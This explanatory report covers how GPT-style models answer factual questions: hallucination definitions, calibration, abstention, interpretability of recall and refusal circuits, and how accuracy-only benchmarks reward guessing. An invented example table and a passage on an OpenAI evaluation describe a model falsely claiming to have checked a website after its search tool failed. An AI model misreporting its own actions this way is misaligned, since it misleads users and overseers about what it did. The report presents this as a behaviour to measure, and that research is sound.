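# How reliably GPT-3 and its successors answer factual questions

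## What does it mean for a language model to be reliable on facts?

A large language model is a computer program that continues whatever text it receives, using patterns learned from a vast body of text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models, and people now ask them questions they once took to a search engine or a reference desk, such as who runs a company, when an election office closes, or which court hears an appeal. These are factual questions, meaning that someone can check the answers against a record or source. A model answers most of them in fluent, assured prose that reads much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

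### How a model comes to have answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. This step, called sampling, usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. The same question can therefore get different answers even though the model hasn't changed.

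The model learns these probabilities in training, most of which is pretraining. It predicts the next token in huge amounts of text, and after each round an algorithm adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output, 175 billion of them in GPT-3) to make the actual next token more likely. The model picks up facts as a by-product, since "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is". But the text has no labels marking statements as true or false, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes this as a major cause of hallucination.

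Post-training is further training that shapes how the model responds. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described a method that was later used, with small changes, to train ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 was trained on those answers. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained the main model to produce outputs with a high predicted ranking. This teaches the model to give answers a contractor would prefer, which is close to giving true answers but not the same. When helpfulness and truthfulness conflicted during training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first, though they had their graders put truthfulness and harmlessness first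 in the final evaluation.

A model's training data also have a knowledge cutoff, a date after which they contain little or nothing. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the company's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. The cutoff matters most for closed-book answers, which a model gives from what it learned in training, without search or documents. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced it. They contrasted the method with "open-book" systems, which first look for relevant text and then answer with that text in view. A chatbot with web search is open-book in this sense, though it still produces its answer by predicting tokens.

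OpenAI's successive models show how each addition affected factual answers. GPT-3 (2020) was trained only to predict text, and Brown and colleagues found that its closed-book answers improved smoothly with size, perhaps because a larger model absorbs more knowledge. InstructGPT (2022) added the post-training described above and made up facts less often, though it still invented some and missed false premises. ChatGPT, released later that year, applied the method to dialogue. When OpenAI (2022) asked both models about Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015, InstructGPT described the visit, while ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506. OpenAI staff told Fortune (2023) that GPT-4 was more accurate partly because of its size and larger training data, and described about six months of further training, some of it on human feedback. The o-series models learned to write out a long chain of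 reasoning before answering, which gives a model a chance to correct its mistakes. They still made up facts, however, and Candid.Technology reported that o3 made more claims than the models OpenAI compared it with, and therefore more correct claims and more false ones. GPT-5 (2025) brought successors to the fast GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 under one name, and OpenAI listed fewer hallucinations among its main advances. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes.

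### One question and eight answers

Suppose an invented town has a Tarnholt Institute for River Research and a Tarnholt Institute for Rural Studies. According to the river institute's records, it opened in 1952, Jonas Reuter directed it until June 2026, and Marta Ellingsen has directed it since. The rural institute opened in 1968, and Pia Sandberg directs it. Dozens of travel sites give 1911 as the river institute's founding year because the older building it occupies has that date over the door. A user asks a chatbot who directs the river institute and when it opened.

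| Answer | Compared with the record |
|---|---|
| "Marta Ellingsen directs it. It opened in 1952." | Correct. |
| "Henrik Vass directs it. It opened in 1963." | Invented. The institute has never had a Henrik Vass. |
| "Jonas Reuter directs it. It opened in 1952." | Outdated. The first half was true until June 2026. |
| "Pia Sandberg directs it. It opened in 1968." | True of the Institute for Rural Studies, which is a different body. |
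| "Marta Ellingsen directs it. It opened in 1911." | The year repeats the travel sites' mistake. |
| "Since the merger, Marta Ellingsen has run the joint institute." | The user had asked who took over after a merger with the weather service. There was no merger. |
| "I don't know. The institute's website should list both." | An abstention. |
| "I have just checked the institute's website: Marta Ellingsen, 1952." | True about the institute. But the search tool had returned an error, and the model had checked nothing. |

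From here on, "hallucination" means a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, whatever the cause, so Vass, Reuter, Sandberg, 1911 and the merger all count. An abstention is a refusal to answer or a statement such as "I don't know", and it is never a hallucination.

The causes are still worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. If the same question is asked again in fresh conversations, and the second attempt names Clara Holm and 1971 while the third names Emil Brandt and 1948, the model has no stable answer and is giving whatever sampling happens to produce. A hallucination that varies arbitrarily like this is a confabulation. In a real case from OpenAI's 2025 article, a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for the researcher Adam Kalai's dissertation and three different dates for his birthday, all wrong.

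Asking again exposes Vass, but not Reuter. The model would name Reuter every time, because he was the right answer until the spring of 2026 and the training text consistently gives his name. A model with GPT-6 Astra's cutoff could hardly produce Ellingsen closed-book. At best, it could abstain or attach a date ("as of April 2026"), which makes the outdated answer true. Asking again wouldn't expose 1911 either, because the model learned that error from people and would repeat it every time. *TruthfulQA* (2021), subtitled "Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods", tests for errors of this sort.

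Deliberate deception, the last row, is separate from all of these, since the facts about the institute may be right. It is deception because the statement does not match the information the model has, and such a mismatch is hard to establish. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer. They had no way to infer that belief, so they measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether the statements are true. Testers can get around this problem by controlling what information the model has. In one evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the model a task that would normally need search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final message did not disclose this. That count may include some oversights, since an omission alone does not reveal an intent to mislead.

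### Two contested words

Critics object to the term "hallucination" for two reasons. First, it suggests perception. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) notes that human hallucinations often come with an underlying disorder, whereas a model has no experiences and works only from probabilities and training data. Second, people use the word for different things. In research on automatic summaries, it meant content that departs from the source document, even if it is true. Ouyang and colleagues used it for information absent from the text the user had supplied. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review, found no consistent definition in use and suggested "fact fabrication" as a replacement.

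Researchers have still not settled on a definition of hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five major conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title, and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but four said their own work had done so.

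*Confabulation* (2024) reports a growing preference for the term "confabulation", partly because it does not suggest perception. But it too comes from psychiatry, where it describes patients who fill gaps in memory with false stories, and it now has two technical senses that nearly contradict each other. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly and sometimes got it wrong by a single letter. Kim and colleagues use the word for errors that no rephrasing, changed instruction or sampling setting corrects. They call an error that some rephrasing does correct a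 "semantic illusion".

So the two papers would classify the sotorasib error differently, and the Reuter error too. Farquhar and colleagues would not count Reuter as a confabulation, because the model gives that answer consistently. Under the definition Kim and colleagues use, it is a clear confabulation, since no wording of the question can get a June appointment out of April data. Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both papers, so the definitions don't come from rival groups. This report uses the 2024 definition from Farquhar and colleagues, mainly because a user can observe this kind of error by asking twice. The persistence test of Kim and colleagues is useful for checking whether the model can produce the right answer at all, but it requires about ten rephrasings and someone who already knows the right answer.

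A hedged guess ("possibly 1963, but I am not sure") falls between answering and abstaining, because it offers a year without presenting it as fact. Kim and colleagues group it with abstentions, but a test that checks only the year will mark it incorrect if the year is wrong.

### Four properties that come apart

A model's reliability on facts includes its accuracy, calibration, willingness to abstain and consistency. Accuracy is the share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer, that it answers correctly. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence, whether stated in words or computed internally, matches how often it is right. Consistency means giving materially the same answer to the same question across repetitions, wordings, users or versions. A version is one fixed set of model weights and settings, and a single product name may cover several versions.

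*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) clearly illustrates calibration. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers that GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time. When GPT-3.5 assigned a similar probability, it was right 55 percent of the time. GPT-3.5's overconfidence is dangerous because such a high probability gives users almost no warning that the answer may be wrong.

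Good calibration is not enough to tell true answers from false ones. A model that gives founding years for 100 institutes, gets 70 right, and attaches 70 percent confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 30 errors. Another model might also get 70 right but attach 90 percent confidence to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40 percent to the other 40, of which 16 are right. It is just as accurate and well calibrated, but its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. If it abstained whenever its confidence fell below 50 percent, its errors would drop from 30 to 6, and its accuracy over all 100 questions would drop from 70 percent to 54 percent.

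Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. An OpenAI article compares two real models of this kind. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got slightly more right than the later gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it almost never abstained and gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind that article, describes an extreme case, a program that has a database of fixed questions and a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it would also never name the director of the Tarnholt institute, or of most other institutes.

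Training can move these properties in opposite directions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the small model Mistral 7B: the pretrained original, one further trained on example answers, and one further trained on both example answers and preferences between answers. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. For GPT-4, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) interprets OpenAI's calibration curves from before and after post-training as a trade-off in which post-training lowers the hallucination rate but worsens calibration. The curves come from multiple-choice questions, so they are only indirect evidence about free-form answers like those in the table.

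Consistency is the easiest of the four to mistake for accuracy. A model that answers 1911 in every conversation, to every user and however the question is worded, is consistent but wrong. A model can also answer correctly only some of the time. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it warned that the model might claim not to know the answer to one phrasing of a question but answer a slight rephrasing correctly. A single correct reply can therefore be luck, and the user who gets it can't see the other replies the model might have given.

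### Reliability and trust

Reliability, then, is specific to a version of a model and a kind of question, and it includes all four properties. How much a user should trust an answer also depends on the stakes and on what the user can see. Someone who needs the director's name for a court summons has far more reason to check the institute's website than someone who wants it for a greeting card. The medical study used the probabilities the model assigned to each option, which an ordinary chat window does not show.

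A fabricated citation can mislead users because citations normally give readers some reason to trust a claim. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, recount a case in which ChatGPT put an American law professor on a list of scholars who had sexually harassed someone, and cited a Washington Post report that did not exist. *DiCal* (2026), which proposes a method for improving calibration, warns that better calibration may also raise users' trust in outputs that can still be wrong.

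Li and colleagues make the same point about accuracy, calling it a paradox that users check a system less as it becomes more authoritative. Their argument is conceptual and legal, but simple arithmetic shows how it could hold. If a chatbot gets 30 answers in 100 wrong, its user soon learns to check every answer and ends up believing none of the errors, whereas if it gets only one in 100 wrong, the user may stop checking and end up believing that one.

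## How does a model produce a factual answer, and where does it go wrong?

A user who reads "Henrik Vass directs it" has only the sentence to judge by. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also trace the computation that produced the sentence and switch off parts of it to see whether the answer changes. They have done most of this work on small open models, because the leading companies don't release the weights of their strongest models.

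### The path of one fact

GPT-3 is a transformer, a design that nearly all language models share. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2 model. Each layer adds two updates to the vector at every position:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update uses parallel units called heads to bring in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward update works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

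Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two early open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, correctly complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In the early and middle layers, feed-forward updates add information associated with the company to the vector at "Music", the last token of its name. Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the final position, where the model predicts the next word. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract the owner from the vector at "Music".

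Geva and colleagues tested this by disabling one part of the model at a time. To see what the name's vector contained, they first converted it into words, as if it had already reached the last layer. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's vector gave words including "Marvel", "Ultron", "comics" and "Stark". Setting the early feed-forward updates to zero reduced the share of such related words by about 88 percent, whereas removing attention updates reduced it by less than 30 percent. Blocking the final position's attention to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the rest of the sentence cut that probability by 35 to 45 percent. This second effect occurred at earlier layers, so they concluded that information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the name.

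The heads play a large part in selecting the answer. In the name's vector, the right answer ranked about 1,000th among all tokens on average, and an attention update moved it to first place in 68 percent of the GPT-2 queries. The last step remains unexplained for the other answers, nearly a third of the total. Geva and colleagues also used only questions that the models answered correctly, so their account describes successful recall, and explaining errors requires extrapolating from it.

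An earlier method, causal tracing, had already suggested that the last token of the name was important for recalling a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and ran each one three times. The first run was normal, and in the second they added random noise to the name's vectors, which usually damaged the answer. In the third they kept the noise but restored a single internal vector to its normal value, then measured how far the probability of the correct answer, here "Seattle", recovered. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered this probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 points, and feed-forward updates contributed far more to this recovery than attention did.

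Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers store facts, where the subject acts as a key that retrieves its properties. To test this, they wrote new facts into one of these layers in GPT-2 XL, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edited model then gave the inserted answer 99.8 percent of the time on a standard test.

Changing a model's answer by editing the layers that tracing picks out doesn't prove that the fact is stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that edits can also succeed in other layers. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that edits carried over poorly when a question reversed the statement or used a synonym. They argue that the edits change "at-times brittle" patterns of words rather than knowledge. The interventions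 therefore show which parts of a network an answer depends on, but not that the network keeps the fact in one place or holds anything as general as a fact.

These results all date from before 2025 and come from models far smaller than today's. Recall also varies between designs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a 2025 comparison, confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models but found that Qwen models, an open Chinese family, rely more on attention. The three steps are a reasonable guess at how a model from late 2026 works in outline.

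### Recognising a name

Those steps produce an answer even when the fact is missing. If the vector for the Tarnholt institute encodes information about rivers, research and an old building but not about a director, the relation still makes a person's name likely, and some name will have the highest probability. For the model to answer "I don't know" instead, another part of the network has to produce that response.

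A model's internal state includes a signal for whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's open Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's vectors down into many separate directions, only a few of which are active at once. Some directions were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name directions, while the misspelt "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name ones. The unknown-name directions were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

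Adding the unknown-name direction to the smaller Gemma 2 chat model's vectors made it decline nearly all of 100 questions. Removing that direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-name direction lowered refusals only slightly on average, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Adding the unknown-name direction also made the recall mechanism's attribute-extracting heads pay less attention to the name, even when the name was famous.

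These interventions are strong, about twice the size of the vectors they modify. Their effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Still, Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with a tool trained on the pretrained model, and the same directions controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have connected refusal to a signal already present in the pretrained model.

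*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed version of this arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. It describes the model in terms of "features", internal units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. When the model was continuing text, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked the same thing as a chat assistant, it replied that it had no record of him. In chat, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for known names and known answers suppress them. "Michael Jordan" activates the suppressing features, and the model answers "Basketball". The "can't answer" features stay active for "Michael Batkin" because that name does not activate the features that would suppress them.

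To test this, Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-name and known-answer features on the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of the sport. Contrary to prediction, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Most interventions had to be large to have any effect, which the researchers took to mean that they had found only part of the mechanism. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures a small fraction of what the model does.

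### The half-familiar name

A model can recognise a name without having the fact it is asked for, and the default refusal seems to depend largely on the name. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

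So Karpathy's name had turned off the refusal without giving the model a paper to cite. The model then guessed a plausible one from things it associated with him, such as deep learning. This may be the most useful finding here for anyone who asks a chatbot about organisations, because many of them are only half-familiar to the model. It could easily treat an institute as known because dozens of travel guides mention it, even if the director's name appears almost nowhere.

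The refusal pathway also responds to factors unrelated to what the model knows. A later item in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that telling a model to play a child made its "I don't know" feature more active on a question it could normally answer.

A study of other models describes the balance differently. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten open models on questions with no answer, or whose answer was missing from the documents supplied. They looked at the scores the model assigns just before its first word and defined a margin:

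margin = score of the best token that starts an answer − score of the best token that starts an abstention

A positive margin means the model will probably answer, and the margin's sign matched the model's behavior in 97.6 percent of cases. Margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some internal signal that an answer was missing. But 27 percent of the unanswerable questions still had a margin of zero or more.

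Models appear to answer unanswerable questions partly because of timing. Components that favour answering build up a margin over abstaining through roughly the first 80 percent of the layers. Components that favour abstaining mostly act after that, often too weakly to reverse it. Tripling the strength of the abstaining components cut unsupported answers from about 30 to 20 percent of unanswerable questions, but raised needless abstentions from 32 to about 42 percent of answerable ones. Even multiplying their strength by 1,000 did not eliminate unsupported answers.

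In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusal comes first and familiarity turns it off, whereas in these ten models the push to answer comes first and refusal is a late correction. Both accounts may be right, since they concern different models and mostly different kinds of question. Nguyen and colleagues also do not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, and their circuit would not explain an outdated answer such as Jonas Reuter.

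### Are there hallucination neurons?

A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward layer, and a model may have hundreds of thousands of them. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a few of them could indicate that an answer is false. For each of six open models, they sampled ten answers per trivia question and kept 1,000 questions the model always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model produced the words of the answer itself. Then they fitted a classifier designed to use as few neurons as possible.

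A classifier can often tell a model's false answers from its true ones using fewer than one in a thousand of the model's neurons, called "H-neurons". On new trivia questions, classifiers using these neurons were 70 to 84 percent accurate, compared with 56 to 68 percent for the same number of random neurons. The classifiers mostly worked on biomedical questions and invented names too, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B was only 43 percent accurate on invented names, which is worse than chance.

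Gao and colleagues then raised and lowered the neurons' activity. With higher activity, models generally accepted more false premises, followed more misleading documents, abandoned more correct answers when a user objected, and complied with more harmful requests. The researchers call this over-compliance and suggest that inventing an answer is one form of it, a way of giving users what they asked for. The neurons' activity could also predict errors in the models before post-training, and post-training changed the neurons little. This fits the view that hallucination begins in pretraining, which a separate statistical argument also supports.

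Two attempts to reproduce the work in 2026 found much stronger evidence that the neurons predict hallucinations than that they control them. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) trained a classifier on each of six kinds of task and tested it on the other five. The score was the probability that a classifier ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.783 on the training task and 0.563 on the others. Part of that drop may reflect the choice of tasks, which included judging the tone of financial news and finding security flaws in code, neither of which is much like recalling a fact. It is harder to explain away the paper's other result, that switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

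*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested only question answering and replicated the prediction in two small models, with scores from 0.61 to 0.97 depending on the questions. But which neurons the method selected depended partly on chance. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close substitute that the method had not selected, and refitting the classifier on resampled data selected a noticeably different set. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

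In their test, switching the neurons off lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, a statistically significant drop. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent. So there is no evidence so far that deleting a few neurons removes hallucinations. Gao and colleagues had warned that simply suppressing the neurons was not enough, and their strongest effects were on compliance rather than accuracy.

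### Rare, reversed and newly taught facts

Recall also depends on how often the training text stated a fact, and in what form. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, answered roughly 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they retrained a smaller model without some of them, and its accuracy on the affected questions fell.

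Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to close the gap through size alone. Chatbots now look up many rare facts on the web instead, but the problem remains when they answer without searching. Models can also learn an error because it is often repeated, such as the year 1911 that travel sites give for the Tarnholt institute.

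A model may also fail to recall a fact when a question reverses the order in which the model learned it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts of the form "The composer of Abyssal Melodies is Uriah Hawthorne". Given the description, the model supplied the right name about 97 percent of the time, but given the name, it almost never supplied the right description. The researchers also trained the model on other facts with the name first, and when they then gave it the description, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The effect also appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time.

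This is expected if recall starts from a subject and looks up its properties. The vector for "Tom Cruise" may contain his mother's name, while the vector for her name contains very little. Models could reverse a statement given in the prompt, so the failure is in recall, not logic. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) partly fixed the problem in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* by also training models on text with the order of words or names reversed. The models then answered many more reversed questions. Well-known facts often appear on the web in both orders anyway. But a small institute's director, say Marta Ellingsen, may be named only on the institute's own page, after the institute's name. A model may then answer "Who directs the institute?" but fail on "What does Marta Ellingsen do?"

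Teaching a model missing facts after pretraining can make it less accurate on other questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2 could already answer them, then trained it on mixtures with different shares of new facts. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it made more errors on other questions, including some it had previously answered correctly. Most of this loss of accuracy came late in training, so stopping early avoided much of it.

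One explanation is that such examples teach a general habit along with the facts, because each one rewards the model for giving an answer it could not have recalled. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", they prevented much of the damage. Developers of later models took a similar approach. Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, attributes better factuality scores to training examples that encourage refusals, and Meta described similar training for Llama 3.1.

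## Why do models guess when they do not know?

A chatbot that wrongly names Henrik Vass as the institute's director has failed twice. It did not learn the real name in pretraining, and after post-training it was still more likely to give a name than to say that it did not know. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, explains each failure separately. It was published in Nature in April 2026, after a preprint in September 2025, and three of its four authors are current or former OpenAI employees.

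"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining would lead to false statements even if the training text contained none. Post-training could then teach a model to abstain, but developers mostly compare models by accuracy, which rewards guessing.

### Telling true statements from false ones

Kalai and colleagues begin with the "is it valid?" problem, a task that looks easier than answering questions. A program receives plausible statements, half of them true and half false, and has to sort them. The true statements come from the training text, which is assumed to be free of errors. The false ones are a random sample of all plausible errors. A language model can do the sorting because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| plausible errors, the rule is to accept a statement only if its probability is above 1/|E|.

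Theorem 1 connects the model's mistakes in sorting with its mistakes in writing:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false. The misclassification rate is the share of the pile that the rule sorts wrongly. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to errors, so it is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for instance, has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the rule accepts and their share of the training distribution.

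The factor of two arises because errors make up only half the pile, so each plausible error accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it on average. If the rule wrongly accepts an error, the model gave that error a probability above 1/|E|, and so generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the pile. If the rule wrongly rejects some true statements, the model generates those too rarely. But a calibrated model still gives the rejected statements the right total probability, so the probability missing from the true ones goes to the false ones.

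Suppose users ask about the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often. A model has learned 800 of them, and for the other 200 it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. The rule accepts the 800 learned dates and rejects everything else, including 200 true dates. Those 200 are a fifth of the true half, so the rule missorts 10 percent of the pile. If "I don't know" counts as a second valid answer to each question, |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, and δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 19.5 percent, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9 percent.

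Pretraining tends to make δ small because it rewards a model for giving high probability to text that actually occurs. If the accepted statements had too much probability in total, scaling down their probabilities would improve the model's score, so training would tend to do this. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss under this rescaling, so δ is zero once no such rescaling helps.

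### Facts that appear only once

Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest when a fact follows no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't infer one person's birthday from other people's. Under Theorem 3, a pretrained model's hallucination rate on facts like these is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. In the paper's example, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of birthday facts.

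Facts that appear only once in the training data are used to estimate how many facts are missing from it, with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. This does not imply that the model forgets the facts it saw once. If a fifth of the entries in a large random sample of birthday notices concern people who appear only once, then about a fifth of new notices will concern people who are not in the sample. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, then relies on the fact that training provides no information about the missing birthdays. Mathematically, one could just as well draw them at random after training ends, so no training method can do better than chance on them.

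In full, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent and has three corrections:

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The second correction can lower the bound substantially. With a 20 percent share seen once and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is only about 8 percent for a million examples, but about 18 percent for 100 million. The bound is also close to the best possible. The supplement describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest, with an error rate of at most about the share seen once.

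The proof makes the strong assumptions that the training text has no errors, that each question has one right answer, worded one way, and that this answer is random and unrelated to every other answer. It also assumes that users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data. The training text may include abstentions, which count as valid. Real text breaks most of these assumptions, and Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data and multiple wordings to raise the error rate. Real models also fail to recall many facts they have seen, which the theoretical memoriser never does.

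Even so, the result helps explain which questions models are more likely to get wrong. Country capitals appear so often that the bound doesn't predict errors about them, and models rarely miss them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that details in town meeting notes may appear only once, and the same is probably true of much of what people ask about small institutions. The result doesn't explain invented references, which have been a prominent source of hallucinations, because authors publicise their work and most titles should appear several times. The paper suggests that the model itself may cause these errors, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

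### Why post-training leaves the habit in place

Santosh Vempala, one of the four authors, said in a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero, since a model only has to abstain whenever it would otherwise be wrong. The authors argue that this hasn't happened because most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention.

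If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average. A model therefore gets a higher average score by guessing whenever its answer has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a grader model to score replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4.

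The paper's own comparison of two small OpenAI models shows how much grading by accuracy alone can distort a ranking. It used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the set, says models should ideally skip questions they are unsure of. The older o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and abstained on the rest. As in OpenAI's earlier comparison, o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy despite making many more errors. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini got 20.2 percent. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from abstaining, since it could answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini.

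### How sure is sure enough?

The classic remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L), a threshold that Kalai and colleagues call t. The model should answer when its confidence is above t and abstain when it is below.

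The model described earlier, which was 90 percent confident in 60 answers and 40 percent confident in the other 40, illustrates the effect of each penalty. It got 70 right and 30 wrong when it answered everything, and 54 right and 6 wrong when it abstained on the 40 it was less confident about.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Score if it answers everything | Score if it abstains on 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
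| 0 | 0 | 70 | 54 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 36 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 0 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model scores 16 points lower if it declines to answer when unsure than if it guesses. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, declining already gives the higher score. With a penalty of 9, even the model's confident answers lose as much through errors as they gain from being right.

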